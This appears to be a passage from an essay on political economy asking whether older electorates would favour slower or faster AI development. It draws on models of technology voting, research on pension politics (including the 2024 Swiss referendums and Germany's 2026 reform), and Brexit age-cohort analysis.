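Populations age because people live longer and have fewer children, and the two causes can have different effects. *A Politico-Economic Model of Aging, Technology Adoption and Growth* (Lancia and Prarolo, 2007) concentrates on longer lives. In its model, people pass through youth, adulthood and old age. The young divide their time between school and unskilled work. Adults do skilled work and pay a fixed share of their income to the retired as pensions. An adult reaches old age with probability *p*, which rises as the population becomes better educated. A higher *p* makes schooling more worthwhile, because education also raises people's income in old age.

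In every period the three groups vote on a new technology. If it passes, everyone pays a tax immediately, and productivity rises in the next period. The retired always vote no, because they would pay the tax and die before productivity rose. Adults would benefit through their pensions, since their children would earn more and pay more into the system. The young would benefit twice, first as workers and then as pensioners.

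If the new technology does not make existing skills obsolete, adults vote yes when

*p × ln(1 + g) > a × ln((1 − s)/(1 − s − i))*

where *g* is the rise in productivity, *s* is the share of income that goes to pensions, *i* is the tax, and *a* is the weight people give to their consumption as adults, compared with a weight of 1 for their youth. The left side is the value of a larger pension multiplied by the chance of living to receive it, and the right side is the pain of the tax.

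Lancia and Prarolo simulate an economy in which *g*, *s* and *i* are all 10%, *a* is 0.3, and the young count for half as much as adults because fewer of them vote. Their formulas give four stages as people live longer.

| Chance of reaching old age | Adults | Young | Retired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 37% | No | No | No | No innovation |
| 37% to 50% | Yes | No | No | Innovation |
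| 50% to 81% | Yes | No | No | No innovation |
| Above 81% | Yes | Yes | No | Innovation |

In the second stage, adults have a majority by themselves. In the third, everyone votes as before, but there are so many retired people that adults lose their majority and innovation stops. Innovation starts again in the fourth stage because the young expect to live long enough to benefit from it. From then on, productivity grows by 10% per period, and young people spend about 42% of their time in school. An economy that starts with too little education never gets past the first stage. Its people have about a 10% chance of reaching old age and spend only 19% of their youth in school.

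In this model, longer lives make adults and young people keener on new technology, but they also give more votes to the retired, who always oppose it. The result depends a lot on *a*, and 0.3 is oddly low, since it means people care less than a third as much about their consumption in adulthood as in youth. If *a* were 0.9, the young would support innovation once *p* passed about 21%, but adults would never support it, however long they expected to live, and innovation would never happen.

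The model also leaves out falling birth rates. Every adult in it has exactly one child, so the retired can never make up more than 40% of the vote in the simulation. With smaller families, they could become a majority. If everyone lived to old age and each young person still counted as half a voter, this would happen once women had fewer than about 1.5 children on average, and birth rates in Japan, Italy and Germany are below that. This calculation overstates the retired share, because it assumes that retirement lasts as long as working life. But in this model, aging through fewer births is worse for innovation than aging through longer lives, because fewer births increase the retired share of the vote without giving anyone more years to enjoy the benefits of innovation.

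### Voters who do not punish slow growth

Older voters could also hold back technology without opposing it, by not caring much about growth. The Oxford political economist Tim Vlandas makes this argument in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (2023). Retired people don't depend on wages, so unemployment and slow growth do them little direct harm, while inflation and pension cuts can hurt them badly. He coined "gerontonomia," from the Greek for old and economy, to describe the stagnant economy he thinks results.

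In Vlandas's account, governments with aging electorates spend more on pensions and less on education and childcare, which would do more for growth. They also keep inflation low even when this means fewer jobs. If the economy then does badly, older voters keep them in office anyway, as long as pensions and house prices hold up. He suggests this happened in Britain, where the Conservatives won nearly 70% of voters over 70 in 2019 after years of disappointing growth.

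His most direct evidence comes from a study with Abel Bojar of 65 elections in more than 25 countries since the 2000s. They found that pensioners were less likely to vote for the governing party when inflation was high, but did not punish it for high unemployment or, to Vlandas's surprise, for a weak stock market. The stock market finding weakens the argument in the previous section that older people will favor fast AI to protect their shares, though Americans rely more on the stock market in retirement than people in many of these countries.

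Vlandas also shows, using data on thirty countries since the 1960s, that growth has been slower in countries and decades with a larger share of people over 65. This is weaker evidence, because aging can slow growth regardless of how people vote, for example because fewer people work. A later article, *Aging advanced capitalist democracies*, tests the theory on 21 democracies with methods meant to separate cause from coincidence, and supports the claim that aging changes how voters respond to stagnation. This is a more serious test, but it covers budgets and growth in general, which may not tell us much about decisions on a particular technology.

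*Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, Alexander-Shaw's reply in the same journal, argues that the British evidence is mixed. Sixty percent of people over 65 in the UK name the economy as an important problem facing the country. Four in ten pensioners want more spending on education, while only three in ten want more on pensions. She agrees that older people can vote for their own interests on a single issue. For example, a plan to make people pay for social care out of their property wealth was one reason Theresa May lost her majority in 2017. But she doubts that older people agree on a whole economic model, and notes that low inflation also suited many businesses.

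Alexander-Shaw takes more seriously the weaker theory that older people tolerate a bad economy without wanting one. Approval of the British government had begun to recover among people over 65 but not among younger groups. She suggests that right-leaning newspapers and social issues may explain this as well as financial security does. Her survey figures are good evidence against the idea that pensioners care only about themselves. But they don't contradict the election results, because people can tell a pollster that the economy matters and still not change their vote over it.

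An older electorate could either hinder AI or help it. If older voters care little about growth, a government gets little credit from them for the growth AI might bring, and has less reason to subsidize AI. But those voters would also be less likely to punish a government for letting AI put people out of work. Mass unemployment is one of the most likely causes of a political backlash against AI, and it may affect an older electorate less. Prices could matter more to older voters. Pensioners should welcome AI if it makes goods and services cheaper, but they would have a reason to object if data centers raised their electricity bills.

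### How AI differs from the technologies in the models

In these models, the older people who resist technology bear a cost before the benefits arrive. It is hard to find a comparable cost of AI for retirees. They have no job to retrain for, and private investors pay for most AI development, so they don't face a heavy innovation tax either. With *c* at zero, the inequality becomes *R > d*, so anyone who expects to live until the benefits arrive should be in favor. Retirees do have to learn some new things as customers, for instance when a bank or a clinic replaces its staff with a chatbot. Many will dislike this, but it is a smaller burden than relearning a job.

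The timing also differs. In Lancia and Prarolo's model, retired voters die before the new technology arrives, because each period represents roughly 25 or 30 years. The forecasts in the previous section put AGI about six years away, and most people who retire this year will live that long. The model therefore describes a vote on long-term research funding much better than a vote on whether a company may release its next system.

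None of the models lets people vote for a technology because it might lengthen their own lives. Lancia and Prarolo assume that people live longer as education improves, but they build in a delay so that voters don't take this into account. If retired voters expected AI to bring them effective medicine within a few years, they would no longer have a reason to always vote against it. The acceptable-risk calculations suggest they might even be its strongest supporters.

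The models also leave out the risk of catastrophe. Including it would give everyone a reason for caution, but older people have fewer years to lose. It would therefore make them more cautious than younger people only if they also stood to gain much less from success, or if they worried about people who will outlive them. Many do worry about their children and grandchildren, but this has little to do with the self-interest in the models.

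A more basic difference is that in the models, society keeps its old technology until a majority or a regulator approves the new one. In most countries, AI companies don't need permission to train a more capable system, so people who want to slow them down have to pass a law. A licensing system or a pause would delay products and lower share prices now, while much of its benefit, a lower risk of disaster, may come years later. By Messner and Polborn's reasoning, older voters should be the hardest to persuade to support it. Rules that require large majorities would also protect fast development. In the US Senate, for example, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

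Data centers are an exception because they usually need local permits. As in the models, residents who don't want change can block a data center just by getting the council to say no.

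## The case that age is a weak guide to political choice

The two predictions so far differ on the sign of β, but they use the same reasoning. Both start from what a person of a given age stands to gain or lose from AI, and both depend on the assumptions that the person votes accordingly and that the government follows. Political scientists have good reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Voters choose parties, not policies

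In 1988 the journalist Henry Fairlie complained in The New Republic about "greedy geezers" who lived well at the expense of the young. The idea that older voters shape policy to suit themselves has been popular ever since. Greer, Lynch and colleagues (2021) call this idea an attribution error in *Ageing Equally*, a chapter of their book *Ageing and Health*. They accept that some governments favor the old, but think older voters are mostly not the reason.

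High pension spending in countries with older populations is poor evidence of political pressure from older voters. If the average pension stays the same, a country with 50% more pensioners spends 50% more on pensions, and with a fixed budget it has less left for schools, even if nobody over 65 votes.

Another part of the argument is that voters choose a party with a whole list of positions, and politicians decide what is on it. Ideology, tight budgets, unions, financial firms and international bodies all influence politicians, who often depart from those positions once in office. Most people also vote for reasons other than self-interest.

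AI policy is especially exposed to this problem because few people vote on it, so a large change in opinion can produce a very small change in votes. As a hypothetical example, suppose two candidates differ only in that one promises to slow AI and the other to speed it up, and 5% of voters choose on that issue alone. If 60% of those voters want AI slowed, the cautious candidate wins by one percentage point. If an older electorate raised that share to 70%, the margin would be two points.

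Greer and colleagues also tested whether older people vote as a bloc. Using surveys from nineteen European countries in each of two years, they compared support for each party among voters aged 55 and over with support among those aged 25 to 39. After they adjusted for income, education, religion, ideology and other traits, older people were significantly more likely to support the party in only 16 of 445 cases, which the chapter describes as fewer than chance would produce. No party was among those 16 cases in both years.

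This test is weaker than it looks. At the 5% level, 445 tests would produce about 22 false positives by chance, but half of those should point the other way, so 16 should probably be compared with about 11. The test also adjusts for age in years. If support for a party rises steadily with age, that adjustment absorbs most of the rise, and the test can detect only an extra jump at 55. It adjusts for ideology too, which hides any effect age has by making people more conservative. Election outcomes depend on unadjusted votes, and in the 2019 European Parliament elections, older people were markedly less likely than those under 35 to vote Green and more likely to vote for conservative or center-right parties.

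Surveys about particular policies give the argument better support. The chapter cites one by Garritzmann and colleagues that covered eight Western European countries. Retired people, like the young, wanted more spending on early education, job training and universities, and opposed more generous pensions. People in their fifties were the ones who wanted more generous pensions and unemployment benefits. That may still be self-interest, since they have a lot to gain from a better or earlier pension, but support for these benefits doesn't rise steadily with age. *Generational conflict*, a comparison across countries, even finds that family benefits are more generous where old people are a larger share of the electorate.

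The best counterevidence comes from Switzerland, where people vote on individual laws. In referendums between 1981 and 2004, older voters overwhelmingly approved better benefits for themselves and tended to reject measures for workers and young families, even after researchers adjusted for ideology. So voters can have age-based interests that don't show when they vote only for parties. If so, age would matter more in a local referendum on a data center than in a presidential election. Greer and colleagues also concede that the divide between old and young is most pronounced in Britain and the United States. That makes their conclusion harder to apply to AI, because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

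Politicians may also act on mistaken beliefs about what older voters want. *Implications of win-win and win-lose policies for the ageing crisis*, another chapter of the same book, argues that talk of an aging crisis can lead governments to protect older voters who never asked for protection. Similarly, a legislator who assumes that pensioners fear AI could vote to slow its development even if no pensioner had demanded it.

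The attribution-error argument would be hard to defend if policy shifted toward older people's preferences in places where the electorate aged but budgets and governing parties stayed the same.

### Children, grandchildren and parents

An argument from narrow self-interest also leaves out concern for family. Bostrom grants that an old person who loves a grandchild may prefer a later AI launch, but he points out that young people may want AI sooner for the sake of the parents and grandparents they love. He guesses that the two concerns roughly cancel out.

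That is a guess about the average preferred date, but β depends on the gap between the dates that old and young people prefer, and concern for family narrows that gap from both sides. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth every year. Thinking only of themselves, an 80-year-old would launch now and a 30-year-old would wait 18 years. If they were grandmother and grandson, and each cared about the other's survival as much as their own, they would want the same date.

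If the grandmother and one grandchild count equally, their best joint choice is to launch almost immediately, rather than halfway between their preferred dates, because their average death rate of about 2.5% a year cancels the gain from the first year of delay. With two grandchildren of that age, all counting equally, the best wait is about two years. The grandmother would wait close to 18 years only if she put her grandchildren far ahead of herself.

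Some evidence suggests that people's concern for their family runs mostly from old to young. *Grey power and public budgets* (Rattsø and Sørensen, 2010) studied Norwegian local governments from 1992 to 2004 and found that concern for family members raised spending on primary schools but had no effect on spending on care for the old. Norway already provides a lot of public care for old people, so their relatives may have seen less need to vote for more. *Pro-elderly welfare states within child-oriented societies* describes a similar split in ten European countries, where working-age people support the old through taxes and spend their private resources on their own children. If the same holds for AI, family concern makes older people more patient without making younger people much less patient.

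Older people seem to respond when young relatives are in difficulty. Grant, Green and Evans (2025), in *Family Matters*, surveyed 4,458 British adults aged 40 and over. About a quarter had close relatives in their late teens, twenties or thirties who were doing badly financially. These people were more likely to support spending on education, childcare and housing, even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. They were no keener on welfare in general, and fear of having to support their relatives did not explain the pattern. This suggests, but does not prove, that they were acting out of affection. Grandparents who see their grandchildren unable to find work might similarly turn against AI, even if it does not harm them personally.

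*View about consumption tax and grandchildren* (Yamamura, 2021) found that people over 60 in Japan who had grandchildren were more likely to accept a rise in the consumption tax, which would reduce the debt left to the young. But the survey asked whether a tax rise was unavoidable, and someone can believe that without wanting one.

It is less clear that having descendants makes people care about problems decades away. Most of the research concerns climate change. PH-PRU (2024), a health research unit, found that British parents have a stronger preference than other adults for climate policies that protect future lives, but parents differ from other people in many ways. Following the same people before and after a birth is more informative. *Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian 2024) did this with a panel of 9,500 Americans, 187 of whom became parents. The new parents' support for immediate climate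 action rose by 4.3 percentage points compared with similar people who had no child, and the effect began to fade after two to four years. In two experiments, prompting people to think about children also made them slightly more willing to make sacrifices for the future.

Studies in other countries found less effect from parenthood. *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* found no clear effect in Britain, and *Does having children increase environmental concern?* (Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley, 2020) found no clear effect in New Zealand. According to the science news service idw, German data from 1984 to 2020 also showed little effect overall, though mothers and fathers differed.

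*For the Future of Our Grandchildren* (Voorintholt, van den Berg and Soetevent, 2025), the most relevant study for older voters, followed 6,216 British parents aged 40 to 79, of whom 562 became grandparents over about six years. The survey asked whether the effects of climate change were too far in the future to worry them, which is close to a direct question about remaining years. Becoming a grandparent changed the answers by 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and the margin of error makes an effect above about 0.13 unlikely. Over the same years, worry in the whole group rose by 0.23 points, a period effect much larger than the effect of becoming a grandparent.

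Voorintholt and colleagues also used a second method, based on the fact that women have children about three years earlier than men. People whose first child is a girl therefore tend to become grandparents sooner, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The researchers found no effect with this method either, but the estimates were very imprecise. With the first method, they did find a small rise in worry among the younger half of new grandparents and none among the older half, which fits the idea that the number of years people have left matters even when they have grandchildren.

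Family seems to sway older people when a relative needs help now, and much less when the harm is far off. AI may fall in between, since its effects on jobs are expected sooner than most climate damage. Someone who expects self-interest to win could still reply that paying slightly more tax out of love for family is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a chance at 20 more years of life. To test this, researchers could compare grandparents with childless people of the same age, health and wealth. If both groups wanted the same AI pace, concern for family could not be having much effect on their views.

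Tulane University's *Having children makes parents more conservative, study finds* reports that older childless people were no more conservative than younger ones once researchers accounted for parenthood. Some of the apparent effect of age may therefore come from having raised children. As more people reach old age without children, the electorate could grow older without becoming more conservative.

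### Differences among people of the same age

Concern for the future varies a lot from person to person, but hardly at all with age. *Responsibility to future generations* uses surveys in 34 countries and finds a negligible correlation between age and concern for later generations. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* finds that this concern is strongly correlated with support for climate policies. If it matters as much for AI policy, voters' concern for future generations would be a better guide to their choices than their age.

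Even purely selfish people of the same age have different interests. A 30-year-old with an illness that kills one patient in ten every year has as much reason to want AI developed quickly as an 80-year-old. Retirees with large stock portfolios gain from an AI boom, while those who live on a state pension may notice only higher electricity bills. *Ageing and Health* finds that countries whose social spending leans most toward the old also have the most inequality among the old, so generous spending on older people does not give them a common interest.

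Beliefs about AI can matter more than any of this. In the same example, where the risk falls by a tenth each year, a 30-year-old who puts today's risk at 1% should want to launch now, while an 80-year-old who puts it at 50% should want to wait about three years. The older person is more cautious, though both are following their own interests. Bostrom notes that people may also misjudge their interests or give pollsters the answer that sounds respectable. Party loyalty can also shape opinion, since voters may take their view of AI from politicians they already trust.

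But a trait that explains little about individuals can still move an electorate. Take the invented β of half a month of delay per year of age, and suppose that the waits preferred by people of the same age have a standard deviation of 60 months. Adult ages have a standard deviation of about 18 years, which contributes 9 months. Age then accounts for

*9² / (9² + 60²) ≈ 2%*

of the variation in what people want. An electorate eight years older would nevertheless prefer to wait four months longer, because the other differences average out. If preferences follow a bell curve, a shift of that size carries between two and three voters in a hundred across the middle, enough to decide a close vote and no other.

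Traits that differ within age groups, such as wealth and health, can also depend on age. Wealth tends to build up over a lifetime, and health tends to decline. If an older electorate votes differently because it is richer, age has affected the result, even though a study that adjusts for wealth would show no effect of age. The claim that age is a weak guide would fail if surveys showed a gap between old and young that was large compared with the spread within each group and appeared in both parties and among both rich and poor.

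### What the evidence has to settle

Reasoning about interests cannot fix the size of β, or even its sign. The answer depends on four questions about how people and governments behave:

- Do older voters get their way when their interests are obvious? Pensions are the easiest test. If a larger share of older voters doesn't change pension policy, it is unlikely to change AI policy through self-interest.
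- Do people's views change as they grow older, or do generations keep the views they formed when young? Brexit, which divided British voters sharply by age, offers a way to tell.
- Does age affect support for policies that cost money now and pay off years later, for risky technologies, and for AI itself? An age gap over pensions need not carry over to a technology whose costs and benefits are so uncertain.
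- Do older officeholders decide differently from younger ones who answer to similar voters? If they do, the age of Congress could affect AI's pace even if the age of the electorate does not.

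## Pensions and the political power of older voters

Most rich countries have pay-as-you-go state pensions, in which this year's contributions from workers pay for this year's pensions. A pension increase therefore transfers money between age groups, and people can work out roughly whether they gain or lose from it. In 1975 the economist Edgar Browning used this to argue that democracies will choose pensions that are too large.

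### Browning's argument

Suppose everyone works for 40 years and is retired for 20, all age groups are the same size, and there is no growth or interest. There are then two workers for each retiree, so raising contributions by one percentage point of wages funds two more points of benefit. A new worker pays the extra point for 40 years and collects the two extra points for 20, so both the total paid and the total received equal 40% of a year's wage. Someone halfway through working life pays 20% and still receives 40%. The last column of the table shows the case of one worker per retiree, where each point of contributions funds one point of benefit.

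| Stage of life | Pays | Receives, two workers per retiree | Receives, one worker per retiree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting work | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Halfway through working life | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Ten years before retirement | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Newly retired | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Halfway through retirement | 0 | 20 | 10 |

In a population where people work from 20 to 60 and live to 80, with two workers per retiree, higher pension contributions would benefit everyone over 20 if savings earned no interest. New retirees would gain most. Interest makes the increase worse for the young, because they could have saved the money instead. If savings earn 2%, people under about 35 lose from the increase, and at 4%, people under about 41 lose. The median voter in this population is 50 and votes for the increase in both cases. The young are a minority, and the future workers who will also have to pay cannot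 vote yet.

Taken literally, this means voters would raise contributions until workers had nothing left to live on. Workers stop supporting increases well before that because the money comes out of their current pay and they can't be sure that later voters will keep the promise of a pension.

Aging affects the vote in two opposite ways. It moves more voters into the lower rows of the table, but it also moves the country toward the last column, where a new worker loses 20 and someone halfway through working life only breaks even. *The Aging Population and the Size of the Welfare State* (Razin, Sadka and Swagel, 2002) uses an overlapping-generations model to show that a larger dependent population can lead a majority to choose lower taxes or less generous benefits. So even if everyone votes selfishly, an older electorate won't necessarily choose higher pensions.

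### A forecast for Germany

Sinn and Uebelmesser (2002), in *Pensions and the path to gerontocracy in Germany*, tried to predict when German voters would start to block pension cuts. They considered a reform that would lower contributions by one percentage point every year from 2001 and reduce pensions to match. People could make up the difference with private savings. For each age group, Sinn and Uebelmesser compared the contributions people would save over the rest of their lives with the pensions they would lose. The two are equal at the "indifference age". People younger than this gain from the reform and older people lose, so it has a majority as long as the median voter is younger than the indifference age.

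They calculated that 51.4% of eligible voters would gain from the reform in 2012. The median voter would reach the indifference age around 2015 or 2016, and by 2018, 53% would be against the reform. From then on, Germany would be a gerontocracy in which the old could make the young pay more. They forecast that the indifference age would also rise by three years between 2000 and 2030, because a growing number of pensioners would make the system a worse deal for workers. But the median voter's age would rise faster.

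The exact date is not very reliable. An earlier version of the calculation gave 2023, and a gap of only one year between the two ages is enough to produce the 53% majority. Sinn and Uebelmesser also assume that all age groups vote at the same rate. Older Germans vote at higher rates, so the change should have come sooner if people voted in their own interest.

German policy has partly followed the forecast. Governments cut future pensions in 1992, 1999 and 2001, and in 2007 parliament decided to raise the retirement age gradually from 65 to 67. But in 2014 a coalition of the two largest political groups raised pensions for many mothers and let people with 45 years of insurance retire at 63 on a full pension. In 2018 parliament guaranteed that a standard pension would stay at about 48% of the average wage until 2025, and in December 2025 it extended the guarantee to 2031 despite protests from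 young Christian Democrats. This reversal suggests that older voters had become dominant, but high employment for much of this period and the pension system's large reserves would have made generosity tempting in any case.

Governments don't seem to time this generosity for elections. Klimke, Potrafke and Reischmann (2016), in *Elections and Pension Policies*, found no short-term rise in spending in or just before election years in 60 years of German pension policy. This is evidence against crude vote-buying, but older voters could still have a steady influence, since a government that always needs their support has no reason to wait for an election year.

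### The Swiss votes of March 2024

Swiss voters have decided on pensions directly in many referendums. On March 3, 2024, they voted on two proposals that the government and parliament opposed. The trade union federation wanted to pay pensioners a thirteenth monthly state pension each year. This would cost about 4.1 billion francs a year at first, and the proposal did not specify who would pay. The youth wing of the Liberals, a pro-business party, wanted to raise the retirement age to 66 by 2033 and then tie it to life expectancy. The extra pension won 58.3% of the vote and the higher retirement age 25.2%, according to the Federal Statistical Office (2024).

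The next table shows how each age group voted, according to a survey of 3,277 eligible voters in gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2024* (2024). The margins of error for the votes are three to six percentage points.

| Age | Turnout | Yes to a thirteenth pension | Yes to a higher retirement age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 43% | 47% | 23% |
| 30–39 | 43% | 46% | 30% |
| 40–49 | 53% | 56% | 18% |
| 50–59 | 61% | 58% | 25% |
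| 60–69 | 69% | 75% | 19% |
| 70 and over | 75% | 59% | 32% |

Much of this fits Browning's argument. People in their sixties had the most to gain from the extra pension, since they had paid most of their contributions and had most of their retirement ahead of them, and they supported it most strongly. People over 70 had fewer years left to collect it. They would lose nothing from a higher retirement age and were the most willing to accept one.

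But self-interest leaves a lot unexplained. About four in ten voters over 70 rejected an extra pension that they would start to receive in 2026, and almost half of those under 30 voted for it. Party mattered more than age. Among Social Democrats, 89% voted for the extra pension, compared with 28% of Liberals, a gap about twice as wide as the widest gap between age groups. Only 11% of yes voters said they voted that way because they would benefit, though people may not like to admit this. About a quarter of no voters objected that the extra pension was unfair to the young.

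High turnout among older people did not decide the result either. If the six age groups had the same number of eligible voters, the turnout and votes in the table would give 58.4% in favor, almost exactly the actual result. With equal turnout at every age, the figure would still be about 57%. Older voters got the pension increase they wanted, but most voters in their forties and fifties wanted it too. The generations hardly disagreed about raising the retirement age, which people under 30 rejected almost as firmly as people in their sixties.

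### Larger cakes, smaller slices

Older voters can win a pension referendum and still see their pensions shrink in the long run. In *Are Aging OECD Welfare States on the Path to Gerontocracy?*, Tepe and Vanhuysse (2009) studied 18 OECD countries from 1980 to 2002, a period in which the median voter began to age much faster than before. They found that aging raised total pension spending but froze or reduced the generosity of individual benefits.

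This can happen easily, because pension spending as a share of the economy is

*retirees per worker × average pension as a share of output per worker*

Suppose a country has 30 retirees for every 100 workers, and the average pension is 40% of what a worker produces. The country spends 12% of its output on pensions. If the number of retirees rises to 45 and the average pension falls to 32%, it spends 14.4%. Pension spending has risen by a fifth as a share of output, even though the average pension has fallen by a fifth relative to output per worker.

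Total pension spending is a poor measure of older voters' power. The economists Friedrich Breyer and Ben Craig reported in 1997 that pension spending rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of GDP for every extra year of the median voter's age, in data on 20 countries from 1960 to 1990. At that rate, an eight-year rise in the median voter's age would add about 3 to 5 percentage points. But they found no significant increase in benefits per retiree, so much of the effect may come from having more people to pay.

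A later study, *Aging and the politics of the welfare state*, covers 30 OECD countries from 1980 to 2010 and separates the median voter's age from the dependency ratio, the number of older people relative to the number of working age. An older median voter was not significantly linked to more generous pensions or higher spending, but a higher dependency ratio was linked to both. The median voter result is the most direct evidence against Browning's prediction, while the dependency ratio result is hard to reconcile with the smaller individual pensions that Tepe and Vanhuysse describe. The two measures' effects are difficult to separate because they tend to rise together, and a large number of pensioners is itself a source of political power.

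The evidence on generosity doesn't rule out that older voters protect pensions from deeper cuts, as Vlandas's theory in *Aging advanced capitalist democracies* would predict. To measure older voters' power, researchers would need to know how much pensions would have fallen with a younger electorate and the same number of retirees. Comparisons between countries can only approximate that.

### Germany's reform of 2026

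Germany is now trying to introduce a partly funded pension system, which Sinn and Uebelmesser thought would be impossible after 2016. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a government commission proposed longer working lives and an end to the full early pension for people with 45 years of contributions. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to carry out the proposals in full, according to ntv's *Merz* (2026).

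By late November the draft law had restored the early pension, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Rentenreform* (2026), but the government plans to make it harder to get. The minimum age for claiming it will rise with the normal retirement age, and from 2029 only years of work, care and child-rearing will count toward the required 45. The labor minister also wants larger deductions from another kind of early pension, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Große Rentenreform* (2026).

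The rest of the plan ties the retirement age to life expectancy, adds a funded pension on the Swedish model, and brings self-employed people and members of parliament into the state system, according to the labor ministry (BMAS) fact sheet *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft* (2026). The ministry calls the plan the largest pension reform since the 1990s and says it puts the young first. The cabinet is due to approve it in December, but Merz does not expect parliament to pass it until spring, ntv reported in October 2026.

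If the reform passes, it will show that an old electorate can accept major changes, though partly because they require little sacrifice from current retirees. A later retirement age doesn't affect them, and BMAS promises that pensions will keep rising. New retirees will have a pension level at least as high as today's while the funded pension builds up. The government's largest concession, the early pension, mainly helps people approaching retirement, who are not much older than Germany's median voter, now in their early fifties. But unions and Social Democrats also strongly support the early pension, so the government may have made the concession more for them than for voters of a particular age.

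Sinn and Uebelmesser also considered reforms that protect existing pensions, and expected those to fail too. Pensioners would not care about them, and workers would oppose them because they would have to build up new savings while still paying for the old system. A self-interested electorate should therefore reject such reforms whatever its age. If one passes anyway, it is probably because workers worry about the system's future or trust the parties that support the reform. The model includes neither factor.

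### From pensions to AI pace

The Swiss vote gives a rough idea of how much age can affect voting when people's interests are clear. Support for the extra pension was about 20 percentage points higher among voters over 60 than among those under 40, who are roughly 40 years younger on average, a difference of about half a point per year of age. If the difference comes from age itself, an electorate eight years older would give such a proposal about four points more support. Four points could decide a close vote, but the extra pension would have won without them.

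Age should usually affect people's votes less on the pace of AI than on pensions, because the effects of AI's pace on different age groups are so uncertain. In Switzerland, 92% of voters found the extra pension fairly easy to understand, and two thirds knew from the beginning how they would vote. A 70-year-old who wants to vote selfishly on AI first has to guess how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and how likely it is to lengthen their life.

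Older voters might press for an AI product as hard as they do for pensions if its benefit were as tangible as a pension payment. If an AI company had a dementia treatment awaiting approval, for example, older people would know what they stood to gain. They would have much less reason to care about the rules for training the next model.

Governments can also avoid a fight with older voters over pensions by raising the retirement age for people who are still working and leaving existing pensions alone. They can similarly protect people over 65 from many of AI's economic costs, though not from an AI catastrophe. If pensioners object to higher electricity bills, for example, a government could subsidize their bills and build the data centers anyway.

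## Brexit and the difference between aging and belonging to a generation

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. The vote resembles a choice about AI more than a pension referendum does, because its effects were uncertain and would last for decades. Researchers also have more than fifty years of data on British opinion about membership, so they can ask whether older people voted differently because of their age or because of when they were born.

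### The vote of 2016

Leave won by 17.4 million votes to 16.1 million, or 52% to 48%. British ballot papers do not record age, so every figure by age comes from surveys. Ashcroft (2016), in *How the United Kingdom voted on Thursday… and why*, surveyed 12,369 people after they had voted. Among those aged 18 to 24, 73% chose Remain. A majority of those over 45 chose Leave, including 60% of those aged 65 and over. Other polls put Remain's share of the under-25 vote at about 70 to 75%, according to Full Fact's *How did young people vote in the Brexit referendum?*

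Many Remain supporters concluded that older voters had decided a future that younger people would have to live in. The Property Chronicle reports that campaigners for a second referendum used this argument. A 20-year-old in 2016 could expect to live with the result for about 60 years, and a 70-year-old for about 15.

The argument is right about proportions, but a large minority in each generation voted the other way. LLAKES, a research center at University College London, found that millennials were 23 percentage points more likely than baby boomers to vote Remain. In absolute numbers, however, more millennials than people over 70 voted Leave, and more boomers than millennials probably voted Remain, because there are so many boomers and they vote at higher rates.

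Higher turnout among older voters widened Leave's margin. *A “People’s Vote”?* (Hearne, 2019) cites turnout estimates of about 65% for young voters and up to 90% for those over 65. *Britain’s pro-Brexit majority has literally died out* (Kellner, 2026) uses 60% and 90%. Britain had about 6 million people aged 18 to 24 and 12 million aged 65 and over. If turnout was 62% among the younger group and 87% among the older, and both had instead voted at the national rate of 72%, Leave's lead of 1.27 million would have shrunk by about half. Equal turnout at every age would have made the result much closer but would not clearly have reversed it.

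### Why surveys cannot separate age from generation

One survey cannot show whether an age effect or a cohort effect produced this pattern, because everyone who is 70 in a given year was born at about the same time. Repeating the survey lets researchers follow a generation as it gets older, but the mood of the whole country may change in the meantime. The three effects are tied together by simple arithmetic:

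*age = survey year − birth year*

The next table uses invented figures for support for EU membership to illustrate the problem. Its last two columns give two explanations for the 2020 figures.

| Group | Support in 1990 | Support in 2020 | If views are generational | If views change with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1940 | 40% (age 50) | 40% (age 80) | 40, no change | 40 − 20 for aging + 20 for a national swing |
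| Born in 1970 | 60% (age 20) | 60% (age 50) | 60, no change | 60 − 20 for aging + 20 for a national swing |

In the generational explanation, people keep their early views, so those born in 1970 remain 20 points more favorable to the EU than the older generation for life. In the aging explanation, the generations themselves do not differ. Each generation's support falls by 20 points over thirty years of aging, but a national swing toward the EU offsets the loss.

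Both explanations fit all four numbers exactly but lead to different forecasts. People born in 1970 will be 80 in 2050. If their views are generational, 60% of them will still support membership. If views change with age and the national mood stays as it was in 2020, only 40% will.

More surveys would not solve this. Suppose support changes by *a* points for each year of age, *c* points for each later year of birth and *p* points for each calendar year. Adding any number to both *a* and *c*, and subtracting it from *p*, leaves every prediction the same. So researchers have to add an assumption from outside the data. VoxEU's *The future of pro-EU sentiment in the UK* explains that some use economic growth as a stand-in for the national mood. Research on Swiss votes relies on how voters rank by age.

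### Half a century of British opinion

Eichengreen, Mari and Thwaites (2018), in *Will Brexit Age Well?*, studied 115,134 answers that people gave between 1963 and 2017 to the British Election Study, which surveys voters around general elections. Almost every round included a question about whether Britain should join, or stay in, the EU or its predecessors.

Eichengreen and his co-authors assume that age and generation act gradually. People aged 19 should think much like people aged 20, and those born in 1985 much like those born in 1986. The national mood, by contrast, can change suddenly, for example in a recession. Their method chooses the age and cohort effects that make this total as small as possible:

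*sum of (answer − cohort effect − age effect)² + λ × sum of (changes in slope)²*

The first part measures how badly the age and cohort effects fit the answers. The second penalizes curves that bend sharply, so a larger λ makes the curves smoother. Whatever the two effects leave unexplained in a particular year counts as the national mood.

Researchers found that people become more Eurosceptic as they age. The probability of supporting EU membership falls by up to 30 percentage points between the ages of 18 and 80, or about half a point a year. Differences between generations are smaller, spanning about 10 points. People born between the world wars were the most favorable, baby boomers were less so, and the most recent generations are more favorable again. On these estimates, most of the age gap in the 2016 referendum came from aging.

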